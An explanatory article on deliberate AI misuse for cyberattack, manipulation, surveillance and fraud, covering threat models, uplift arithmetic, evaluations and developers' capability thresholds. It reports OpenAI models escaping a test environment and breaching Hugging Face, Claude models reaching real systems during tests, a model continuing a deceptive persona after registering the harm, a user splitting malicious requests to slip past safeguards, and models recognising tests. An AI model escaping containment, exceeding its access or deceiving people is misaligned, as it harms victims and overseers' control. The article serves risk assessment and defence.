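# Deliberate misuse of AI for cyberattack, manipulation, surveillance and fraud: threat models, capability thresholds and evaluations

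## What counts as deliberate misuse of AI

Deliberate misuse of AI means using an AI system to cause harm intentionally. The system is usually general-purpose, like those behind chatbots and coding assistants, and can write text and software, produce images and voices, and carry out long tasks on a computer. People have used such systems to break into computer networks, sway opinion under false identities, watch and profile populations, and cheat others out of money. Researchers, AI companies and governments study these uses to judge how much danger a given model adds and decide what to do about it.

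Intent separates misuse from the other ways AI does harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with the guidance of more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. A malfunction is a system failing or behaving in an unexpected and harmful way. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from wide deployment across society. The same wrong medical advice could result from a malfunction, when a chatbot gives it to a patient, or from misuse, when a person has the chatbot write it to sell a fake cure.

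Others sort by impact instead. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, separate misuse and crime from damage to the information environment, so a deepfake video meant to mislead voters falls under the second heading even though somebody made it on purpose. This matters when counting incidents. The figures they cite from an OECD database of media reports rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025, but those records include disputes over automated decisions as well as deepfake fraud. The totals therefore show a rise in reported problems, but not how many of those problems were misuse.

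Accidents fall outside the definition even when they look like attacks. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Nobody had intended the models to access real systems, and Anthropic later attributed the incidents to a misconfigured test environment (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

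An AI system acting against its instructions is a harder case. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes dangerous actions "that no human directed". The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The attack was not misuse because no person was behind it, but assessors of misuse should still consider it because someone could ask a similar model to do the same thing.

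### Four categories, and the traffic between them

In a cyberattack, someone breaks into computer systems to steal, spy or do damage. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes criminals among Anthropic's users who stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment-card records. They then posted the data on a public website to pressure the company into paying.

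Large-scale manipulation is mostly done through influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. A French advertising agency in the same set of cases, whose political line changed depending on which client was paying, used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

The plainest case of surveillance misuse is an operator in China who used Claude in place of a team of analysts to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhist groups and followers of Falun Gong. Each dossier noted anything that might serve as leverage over its subject. As an example of fraud, Bengio and colleagues mention executives who authorised transfers of millions to criminals who used cloned voices to impersonate someone the executives trusted.

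Anthropic picked its cases because they were the most notable and novel it had found, and it can only see its own users. So although the cases are good evidence of what people attempt, they don't reliably indicate how often people attempt it.

The categories are convenient for planning tests, but actual misuse crosses them. One French-speaking member of the extortion ring also ran a shop for stolen payment cards. The shop offered buyers the cardholders' personal details and a map of their addresses, and the platform behind it also held a breached telecoms dataset of about 400,000 records with bank account numbers. Data from a break-in had thus become goods to sell to fraudsters. Fraud can also lead to a break-in. Qiao and colleagues cite an FBI warning about callers who use AI-generated voices to pose as senior American officials to get money, sensitive information or access to accounts.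 Depending on what the victim hands over, the same call is a fraud or the first step in an intrusion.

Profiling supports manipulation in much the same way. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build an election platform aimed at Malaysia, feeding it census data and millions of voter records to exploit divisions of race, religion and royalty in each of the country's 222 constituencies. The operators used the resulting profiles to decide whom to target and with what, then used about a thousand fake accounts on X to create the appearance of a crowd.

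Fake accounts are the asset that transfers most easily between categories of misuse. Influence operations use them to inflate a politician's popularity, and romance fraudsters use them to pose as the person the victim falls for. Anthropic also found a commercial surveillance vendor preparing more than 255 of them, probably to get inside the communities it was profiling. If an assessor finds that a model is good at running convincing fake personas, that result is therefore relevant to manipulation, fraud and surveillance, even if the test was written for only one of them.

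### The 2018 forecast

Specialists described most of this before the tools worked well. After a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 on AI, security, drones and terrorism, Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues published a long forecast, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They defined malicious use loosely, as every practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and judged harm from the victim's point of view. They excluded unintended harm and indirect effects such as mass unemployment.

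They argued that, without better defences, AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the character of threats in general. They based this on a few general properties of AI. A trained system can often do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and anyone who copies it or gives it more computing power gets more of the task done. AI also lets an attacker stay anonymous and at a distance from the victim. New methods spread fast because researchers publish them.

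Their main example of expansion was spear phishing, in which an attacker sends a fraudulent message tailored to one recipient. It works better than mass mailing, but somebody had to research each victim and write each message, so attackers had to choose between many crude attempts and a few good ones. Automating the research and writing largely removes the need to choose. More people can carry out the attack, run it more often, and target victims who previously weren't worth the effort.

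*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* described new threats that include using AI for tasks hardly any human can do, such as imitating a particular stranger's voice, and attacking the AI systems that defenders install. The paper also predicted that attacks would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI.

Eight years later, the direction of the 2018 predictions looks right. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time, and they report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers actively use general-purpose AI. Anthropic describes lone operators sustaining campaigns against many victims, work that would have taken a skilled team a year earlier. Its investigators no longer treat an operation's sophistication as a clue to who is behind it, which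 is very close to the 2018 concern about tracing attacks.

Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that real-world manipulation with AI was documented but not yet widespread. They found no systematic data on how common or severe AI-enabled fraud is. Victims are often too embarrassed to report this kind of fraud.

Surveillance has also become less prominent in discussions of AI misuse. Brundage and colleagues grouped it with persuasion and deception under "political security". The 2026 review, deliberately limited to risks at the frontier of AI capability, has chapters on criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, but none on surveillance. Judging by the cases Anthropic published seven months later, people do misuse AI for surveillance, so the missing chapter is a gap in the review.

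### Who gains, and compared with what

A threat actor is a person or group that carries out or attempts the harm, and is best described by skill, resources and aim. Anthropic's cases include suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, spyware vendors, state propaganda organizations and individuals with a political grievance. Calling them all "bad actors" hides what an assessor most needs to know, which is how much a model adds to what each can already do. The same model may greatly expand a novice's abilities but only reduce an intelligence service's staff costs.

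That difference is called uplift, meaning how much more an actor achieves with an AI system than with the best other tools available. For example, an operator aligned with the Chinese government, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to recruit informants in Syria. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they came in and checked the deception for mistakes. Interpreters and translation software already exist, so only what Claude added beyond them counts as uplift, and that is harder to estimate than its total contribution. Anthropic uses a looser measure, comparing the speed, scale and depth of harm done with AI to harm done without it.

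Uplift depends on what an actor achieves, which can differ from how much they produce. The French agency produced 8,913 articles, but most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real readers. If the aim was to change minds, the uplift may have been close to zero. An assessor who measures output will nearly always misjudge uplift in such cases. This is one reason to start by writing down a threat model, an explicit account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, against whom, and where AI would help.

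Developers also cannot simply leave the harmful abilities out, because AI is dual use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Brundage and colleagues considered it dual use in the same sense as human intelligence. Their example was software that examines other software for flaws, since people must find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it.

Developers therefore rely on safeguards, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit misuse. They train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious patterns across accounts, and ban users. Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model, but anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it themselves. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where no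 one is monitoring. They also say that open-weight models have large benefits for research and business, especially for people with fewer resources.

### Why a single request reveals so little

Even a developer who runs the model and watches it closely sees requests, and has to guess at purposes. In April 2026 Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to play the lovers in a network of more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 people, on a service advertised as fully human. The instructions to the model read like those of any companion or role-play app. Nothing inside a conversation showed that the person at the other end was paying by the message or believed the persona to be real. (This was not purely a problem of visibility. In a small number of sampled exchanges the model's own reasoning did register the harm, and the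 conversation carried on in character.)

Some actors make their requests look innocent. An Iranian user building phishing pages and spyware broke the project into pieces that each resembled ordinary web development. Nine in ten of the openly malicious requests were refused, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards did less well once the user spread the work over later, smaller sessions. Checks on single requests will tend to catch careless people. In biology, Anthropic likewise regards open malice as a sign that the actor is not very sophisticated.

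It is just as easy to mistake legitimate work for misuse. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the July break-in, they tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the intruder's activity. The providers' safety filters blocked them, so the team switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It is hard to see how they could from the text alone, because an attack command is the same whether someone is running it or studying it. Looser filters would have made the investigation easier, but they would also have helped the next intruder.

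Sometimes the same person has both legitimate and malicious purposes. One extortionist in Anthropic's cases claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from companies for properly reporting security flaws, and had also broken into and extorted those same companies.

The account's history, the payment method, other accounts on the same server, the work done over several weeks and sometimes an outside tip provide better evidence of intent than the request itself. Anthropic began looking into a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after investigators who track the Wagner mercenary group contacted the company. Gathering such evidence takes time and depends on retained records, so a judgement about intent often comes after some of the harm has occurred.

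### When the user is a state

Almost everyone agrees on what the harm is in theft or fraud, but there is less agreement about surveillance, because governments do a great deal of it and also write the laws on it.

In Mali, a consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build Lakana 360, a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order to release certain surveillance records. At the operator's request, the warrant check was removed from the part of the system that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and the data has no expiry date. In China, a municipal cyber police unit used Claude to track politically sensitive incidents, and a local state security bureau wrote its staff a manual on using AI for such work. The Chinese officials appear to have been carrying out their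 official duties.

Defining misuse as breaking local law would probably include Lakana 360 but might exclude the Chinese bureau's reports, even though the two systems do similar things to the people they watch. The victim's point of view, which Brundage and colleagues adopted, covers both but, read literally, also covers a court-approved wiretap on a kidnapper. Anthropic forbids its users to conduct non-consensual surveillance or profiling, or to violate civil liberties and human rights. This seems closer to a good definition, but a company's rules bind only its customers. Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped further engineering help, but Lakana 360 kept working because it runs on local models in the service's own facilities.

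None of these standards is satisfactory alone. Qiao and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by excluding military uses. That is reasonable for a study, but it gives little help to someone assessing surveillance, where state agencies are among the most likely users. The assessor has to list those agencies as threat actors like any others, describe their skill, resources and aims, and state explicitly which standard makes a given use a harm.

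## How to build a misuse threat model

A threat model turns a worry, such as criminals using a chatbot for fraud, into a chain of checkable claims. The assessor names a harm, describes who would cause it, lists the stages that person must complete, identifies the stage that holds them back, and records how well they do without AI. The assessor needs all of this before judging what AI would change and choosing a test for that change. Assessors who start with the test, usually because a benchmark is already available, end up with a score but no clear idea which harm it relates to.

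### From a harm to a test

In a hypothetical case, criminals pose as a supplier and trick companies into paying false invoices. "Fraud" is too broad a name for this harm because romance scams and stolen cards have different victims and stages. "Companies lose money to false invoices, in dollars per year" is narrow enough to model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends choosing which harms to model by starting from the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and looking for them in past disasters, expert surveys and workshops (*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, 2026). This suits a developer who mainly fears catastrophe, but it would leave out smaller harms such as invoice fraud. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) starts instead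 from combinations of actor, target and method of attack. It discards the unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates and keeps nine, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.

The next step is to profile the actor. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes actors by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. One of its worked examples is a gang of five people seeking quick money, which could easily be the invoice fraudsters.

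| Attribute | Lowest to highest tier | The gang |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Types prompts; breaks new ground in the field | Builds workflows around models |
| Prior knowledge of the field | None; mastery | Knows the concepts, can follow instructions |
| Organisation | One person or a tiny cluster; an institution of 100 or more | Small group, informal leader |
| Infrastructure | Public resources; large permanent facilities | Its own purpose-built systems |
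| Money | Under $1,000; over $10 million | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | Under a day; over six months | A day to a week |

The profile needs this much detail because "moderately capable" could describe both this gang and a lone graduate researcher with deep knowledge, little money and months to spare. The gang needs AI for facts about its targets, while the researcher needs it for help with planning. Assigning the tiers still takes judgement. Zhang's prose describes the gang as having "intermediate" AI skills and rented infrastructure, but the profile places it one tier higher on both.

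What the actor already has matters as much as what AI adds. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* illustrates this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how difficult the harm is to cause, not how severe it is. The ladder is the actor's resources, such as money, skill, staff or access. AI adds some of the missing rungs, and the gap that remains is the actor's distance to harm. Propagandists, for instance, may have all the text they need but no audience that trusts them, as happened to the French advertising agency. The comparison has one flaw, which is that a climber can step over a missing rung, while an actor may lack something essential, as when a fraudster has no way to collect the money.

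The assessor therefore needs a list of stages. For cyberattacks, the assessor can borrow one from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour in real incidents into 14 tactics, from reconnaissance to the final damage. No equivalent exists for manipulation, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts. The assessor has to write the list for manipulation from scratch.

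The invoice fraudsters have to research a company, set up a believable supplier, write to the right employee, get past the email filter, persuade the employee to pay, and collect the money. Suppose persuasion works 1.5% of the time, collecting always works, and each of the other four stages works 90% of the time. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of about 1%. If AI made those four stages perfect, the chance would rise only to 1.5%, but if it made only persuasion perfect, the chance would rise to about 66%.

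Persuasion is therefore the bottleneck, the step that most limits how often an attack succeeds or how far it spreads. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to find such steps and concentrate their safeguards there.

The baseline is what the same actor achieves without AI, and the estimated effect of AI can depend heavily on it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, UC Berkeley, 2026) cites a phishing experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on the link in a fully automated, personalised message. Ordinary phishing messages got 12%, and human experts did about as well as the AI. By these figures, a gang that could otherwise send only ordinary messages would get four and a half times as many clicks with AI. A gang that already employed an expert would get about as many clicks as before, though it might save the expert's salary.

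Once the baseline is fixed, the assessor can say what AI changes. CSIS suggests looking at speed, scale, reliability, concealment and the expertise required. It also suggests recording which human tasks and physical obstacles remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders. For the invoice fraud, the assessor might claim that a cloned voice on the phone doubles the share of employees who pay.

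The test should then measure that claim. An uplift trial, which compares people who have AI help with people who do not, could have volunteers try to persuade other volunteers in a mock finance department. A hacking benchmark would be useless here. The actor's profile determines much of the design. Zhang would allow several sessions, because the gang's members can divide the work and come back to it. The testers' elicitation, meaning their effort to get the model's best performance, should match the gang's skill and budget. Zhang also wants developers to publish the profile before the test, much as medical researchers register trials in advance, so that nobody can choose a convenient attacker after seeing the result.

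### The arithmetic of expected harm

Once the stages and the baseline are on paper, a rough total is a matter of multiplication:

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × loss per success

The figures in this example are invented. If 1,000 fraudsters each make 2 attempts a year, succeed 1% of the time and take $1 million per success, they succeed 20 times and cause $20 million of harm a year. If AI doubles the number of fraudsters, triples the attempts each one makes and raises the success rate to 1.5%, there are 180 successes and $180 million of harm. The harm grows ninefold although no single factor more than triples, so several modest improvements can together produce an increase that an assessor should worry about.

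Because the factors multiply, logarithms can divide the growth fairly among them. The logarithm of 3 is half the logarithm of 9, so the extra attempts account for half of the growth, the extra fraudsters for about 32% and the better odds for about 18%. Murray and colleagues use the same method to find which factor drives the risk in each of their scenarios.

But suppose the fraudsters depend on people willing to receive stolen money and pass it on, and these people can handle only 40 payments a year. Then the total is $40 million, and 140 of the 180 expected successes yield no money. Past records would not reveal this limit because the baseline of 20 successes is below it, so an assessor who scaled up from those records would overestimate the harm by a factor of four and a half. Once the limit is reached, better messages do not increase the harm, but anything that helped the criminals move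 twice as much money would double it, even if their phishing did not improve.

Murray and colleagues built their nine models from the same four factors, but used ranges instead of single numbers. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer drew a value from each range and multiplied the values, repeating this many times to produce a spread of possible yearly losses. With the best AI of autumn 2025, average simulated losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Unlike in the invented case above, the number of attempts per actor was never the largest driver. The reasons given include the greater risk of detection by police and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks.

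The team chose scenarios partly because it expected AI to help in them, so seven out of nine is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general. The team also advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. For now, the numbers are useful because an expert who disagrees can point to the particular one that looks wrong.

### Replacing single guesses with linked probabilities

A figure like "1% chance of success" combines several factors that vary separately, such as the quality of the message and the strength of the victim's email filter. In their Berkeley paper, Jackson and colleagues propose separating these factors with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a few possible states, each with a probability. Arrows connect each variable to those it influences, and a table gives the probability of the outcome for every combination of influences.

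Their example ends in whether an employee opens a malicious email. A stripped-down version, again with invented figures, needs only four lines.

| Message | Email filter | Chance the employee opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing | Weak | 20% |
| Convincing | Strong | 4% |
| Clumsy | Weak | 10% |
| Clumsy | Strong | 2% |

If half the messages are convincing and, independently, half the filters are weak, the overall chance is 9%. If a test then shows that a new model makes every message convincing, the assessor changes that one input and the chance rises to 12%. If every company also installed a strong filter, the chance would fall to 4%, lower than before the new model appeared, which a list of the model's abilities could not have shown.

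An investigator can also use the network to infer causes from an outcome. If an employee has opened a malicious email, the probability that the filter was weak rises from 50% to 83%, and the probability that the message was convincing from 50% to 67%. It therefore makes sense to check the filter first.

In the full proposal, the final variable would be the level of risk, perhaps "low", "medium", "high" or "intolerable", and the probability of a given level could trigger a decision such as pausing a release. The paper concedes that statistics cannot determine how much risk is intolerable.

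The method has drawbacks that don't appear in the small example. A variable with ten influences, each with two states, needs a table with 1,024 rows. The arrows cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot represent attackers who change their methods after the filters improve. Someone also has to keep revising both the structure and the numbers.

In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues note that most current threat models treat their factors as independent, and that this is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If two steps each succeed half the time, the chance that both succeed is 25% if they are independent, but 50% if the attackers who manage one step always manage the other. A threat model with ten factors has 45 pairs that could be dependent, which is a good practical reason to keep threat models small.

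### How far to trust the inputs

The Berkeley researchers have built only toy networks so far. To fill in a real one, they would combine historical records, academic research, test results and expert opinion. They would treat an expert's guess as a small imaginary dataset. If an expert estimates a 10% success rate and the assessor gives that guess the weight of 20 observations, it counts as 2 successes in 20. If 80 real cases then contain 24 successes, the combined estimate is 26 in 100. The main attraction of the method is that the guess carries less weight as evidence accumulates, but this only happens if there is new evidence to add.

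Test results are the easiest input to get. The workshop participants thought these results were much better at showing whether an ability exists than how often people would use it or with what effect. Models may also detect that they are being tested, and developers may tune them to do well on the test. A test can also measure something far from the misuse being estimated. Murray and colleagues tied their estimates to two benchmarks of hacking tasks. Neither measures persuasion, but the team used them even for phishing because it had nothing better.

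Incident records, by contrast, document real harm but seldom show what part AI played in it. Attackers rarely publish their failures, victims often keep quiet, and estimates of the damage differ widely between sources. Security companies may also exaggerate a threat that their products address, as the Berkeley paper points out. As AI becomes an ordinary part of criminals' work, fewer attacks can serve as a baseline for what criminals would achieve without it. According to the workshop paper, researchers may eventually have to measure uplift by recruiting people for trials.

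That leaves a lot to experts, who are scarce and disagree. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. One estimated that harm-related activity with AI would be a third of the baseline without it, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer however capable the imagined AI was. The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied more than their estimates of probabilities, and quantities have no upper limit.

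To save time, the same team had a language model play five experts with different backgrounds. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were sometimes 70% lower. For the one scenario that both groups estimated, the model's figure for the added risk could be less than a tenth of the humans' figure. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Asking an AI model how dangerous AI models are is also somewhat circular, and the workshop paper warns that this problem may grow as models get better at recognising when someone is assessing them.

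Models of common crimes can be checked against past records, which don't exist for catastrophes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures don't change, something in the model needs fixing. Until someone has checked a model this way, its outputs are better for ranking than for measuring. For example, two models may disagree about the total damage but agree that stronger email filters would prevent more of it than staff training.

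### Where threat models go wrong

The most obvious mistake is to leave out the baseline, meaning what would have happened without AI. In discussing AI's effect on phishing, the Berkeley paper cites an industry group's count of phishing attacks, which rose by 311% between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025. Half of that period came before ChatGPT, so the rise can't be used to measure uplift without an estimate of how much phishing would have grown anyway.

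A subtler version is to compare each new model only with the previous one. Suppose a developer accepts any model that adds less than 50% to the risk, and each release adds 20% to the risk of the one before. After five releases the risk is about two and a half times what it was, even though every release met the rule. The Berkeley researchers worry that such comparisons make growing danger look normal, and they would rather compare each model with what people can do without AI.

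Many assessments also describe only one kind of attacker, or none. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve developers and found that at least four describe no attacker in connection with hacking. Describing an average attacker is hardly better, because a few experts may cause most of the harm. The 1,000 fraudsters in the invented example could be 990 novices who succeed 0.5% of the time and take $100,000 per success, plus 10 experts who succeed half the time and take $1.9 million. The averages would still be about 1% and $1 million, and the total would still be about $20 million. But the 10 experts would cause 95% of the harm, and a test with novice volunteers would miss nearly all of it.

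*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats a capability score as an input to a risk model, whereas many assessments treat it as the result. Treating capability as harm can overstate the danger. A model that writes flawless phishing messages adds little harm if the fraudsters already wrote good ones and could not move the money. It can also understate the danger, because an unremarkable ability, such as keeping hundreds of conversations going at once, may remove the limit that was holding the fraudsters back.

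Finally, small harms add up. American victims sent the FBI 193,407 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2024, with reported losses of just over $70 million, or about $360 per complaint. A threat model that starts from the worst outcomes would leave out each of these cases, yet AI that helped many petty criminals a little could do more total damage than AI that helped one gang a lot. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as an open question for developers' capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards or a halt. In the meantime, an assessor can use the same multiplication for petty crime as for disasters.

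### Do novices or skilled groups gain more?

Most developers' policies concentrate on novices, with good reason. Novices are numerous, and they mainly lack knowledge, which a model supplies at low cost, however many questions they ask. Murray and colleagues estimated that amateur phishing gained more from the AI of autumn 2025 than any of the other eight scenarios did. That estimate deserves some caution because it came from simulated experts and from benchmarks that do not test persuasion.

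Skilled groups already have most of the abilities an attack requires. They can tell when a model is wrong, build tools around it, and alter an open-weight model to suit their needs. They can also afford to run models for longer, and Zhang cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that larger computing budgets raise success rates on hacking tasks. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such groups could do the most harm, but suggests they may get less immediate value from AI and pay more attention to international norms. The point about norms seems optimistic for groups whose job is to break into other countries' networks.

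The evidence against large gains for elite groups is weaker than it looks. For espionage by the most capable states, Murray and colleagues estimated a lower expected harm with the AI of autumn 2025 than without it. Part of the drop was an artefact of the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded rare, very large losses and lowered the average. The rest came from the experts' view that AI tools would mislead a top team and slow it down. That view has held up poorly, since, as CSIS points out, OpenAI's models climbed much of the ladder on their own in the Hugging Face break-in.

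Across all nine scenarios, the actors' skill did not predict who gained most. This makes sense if the gain depends on what limits each actor. The same model can explain things to someone who lacks knowledge and do work for a team that lacks time.

Novices may well gain more from AI in proportion, while experts add more harm. With the 990 novices and 10 experts above, doubling the novices' success rate adds about $1 million in harm a year, and doubling the experts' attempts adds $19 million. For the novices to add as much, their total would have to grow about twentyfold, for example through five times as many novices with four times the success rate. That is plausible for a crime where AI removes the main obstacle. A threat model that includes only one group could therefore be badly wrong in either direction.

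## Where developers and regulators set capability thresholds

A threat model can show that a new AI system would help hackers or fraudsters, but not how much help is too much. Developers try to decide that in advance by setting capability thresholds. Setting them early makes it harder for a company to rationalize a release once it has a finished model and competitors are close behind.

Most of these thresholds appear in frontier safety policies, in which a developer explains how it will test its most advanced models for severe risks and what it will do about them. Twenty companies have promised to write one since May 2024. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

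### Four ways to draw the line

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes thresholds based on training compute, capability, outcome and estimated risk. They apply at different stages between building a model and someone being harmed.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Legislators find it attractive as a threshold because the developer knows the figure before the model is tested. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. But compute is only loosely related to danger. A small model built solely to clone voices could be more useful to fraudsters than a general model many times its size.

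A capability threshold describes something the model can do, or help a person do, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected software. Testers can check for this ability before release, and it is more directly related to the danger than compute is. But greater ability does not always cause more harm. For example, a model might make fraudsters' phone calls more persuasive when they cannot move any more stolen money.

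To set an outcome threshold, a developer first names a harm and then asks whether the model would help cause it. Meta takes this approach in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, reasoning that the catastrophes worth preventing change more slowly than the abilities of AI models. This ties the test to something people care about, but the developer has to write and simulate a whole scenario, much of which has nothing to do with AI.

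A risk threshold would limit the expected harm itself, for instance by ruling out any model expected to add more than $100 million to yearly fraud losses. Expected harm is in principle the right quantity to limit, but the estimates are too uncertain to base the decision on, as Murray and colleagues warned about their own figures for cyberattacks.

Capability thresholds are the most common choice because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more informative than compute. The Forum suggests using compute to pick out the models that need scrutiny, then comparing each with a reference model to see whether its abilities have materially changed. The comparison works only if the reference model stays the same from one release to the next.

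### The published thresholds

OpenAI has two sets of thresholds. Its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), has two levels. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical one opens a new route "with no ready precedent". OpenAI wrote the other document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. Meta's entries in the table come from the second version of its framework. For Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, the cyber column uses the wording the Frontier Model Forum recorded in January 2026, and the other columns follow METR's comparison of December 2025.

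| Developer | Cyberattack | Manipulation | Surveillance | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own policy (April 2025) | **High:** removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". **Critical:** finds zero-days of all severities in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Dropped in this version | None | None |
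| OpenAI, legal framework (2026) | **Tier 1:** gives help equal to public resources, or material help with known methods. **Tier 2:** as High, but described as substantial uplift to small organisations. **Tier 3:** same as Critical | "Exploratory", with no tiers | None | None |
| Anthropic (January 2026) | Can "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example through new chains of zero-days, complex malware or extensive intrusions that are hard to detect | None | None | None |
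| Google DeepMind (January 2026) | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Has a threshold | None | None |
| Meta (version 2) | **Cyber 1:** substantially lowers the barrier to, or cost of, an attack causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. **Cyber 2:** automates the discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software, with the same result | None | None | **Cyber 3:** the same scale of harm through long-form fraud, extortion and scams |
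| Microsoft (January 2026) | **Medium:** partly automates separate tasks in low-level attacks by a low-skilled actor. **High:** gives "meaningful uplift" to a low-to-medium-skilled actor in highly disruptive attacks. **Critical:** does so for a low-skilled actor exploiting major vulnerabilities, or lets a well-resourced expert use novel strategies against hardened targets | None | None | No separate threshold; the Medium cyber level includes phishing and spoofing |
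| Amazon (January 2026) | Gives "material uplift", beyond public research and tools, that lets a moderately skilled actor find new high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | None | None | None |

In January 2026, Meta's first cyber outcome was the end-to-end automated compromise of a corporate-scale network protected by best practice. Under version 2, the model only has to make a ruinous attack substantially easier or cheaper, against a victim whose security is typical for an organisation of its kind. A model can therefore meet the new description without working alone or beating the best defences. However, the new wording requires large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, which the January wording did not mention. Meta also used to ask whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. For most purposes it now asks whether the model would "substantially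 contribute", so a model can meet the threshold even when a rival's product offers similar help.

OpenAI has promised a revision too. On 18 August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to reflect what future models can do and where they operate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way.

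OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) still applied the April 2025 definition of Critical when it found that the company's Astra model had reached that level, although OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model did. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said on 28 September that the company was still "working on a framework" for the safety documentation it wants before large training runs. Citations of an OpenAI threshold should include the version's date, because the 2025 definition of "Critical" may change.

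### Help for non-experts and attacks without people

The Frontier Model Forum finds two recurring ideas behind the differently worded thresholds. One is that a model significantly helps people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks. It might supply specialised knowledge, fix errors or give step-by-step instructions, reducing the skill, money or time an attacker needs. The concern is mainly that there could be many more attackers, because many people who might want to rob a company don't know how.

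The other idea is a model that carries out an entire attack by itself once given a goal. Human operators get tired and can attend to only a few victims at once, whereas copies of a model can work on many targets day and night. Autonomy therefore adds to expected harm by letting each attacker make more attempts, while help for non-experts does so mostly by increasing the number of capable attackers.

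A model could cross either threshold without crossing the other. One that teaches patiently but cannot operate a computer might turn novices into competent hackers. A capable agent that needs an expert to set it up might not help novices at all, yet still multiply the expert's output. The thresholds also call for different evidence, since an uplift trial measures how much a model helps people and a cyber range measures what it can do alone.

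Nearly every company also treats finding zero-days as a major step. Installing the latest updates protects against attackers who rely on known flaws, but not against those who can find new ones, at least until defenders find the same flaws.

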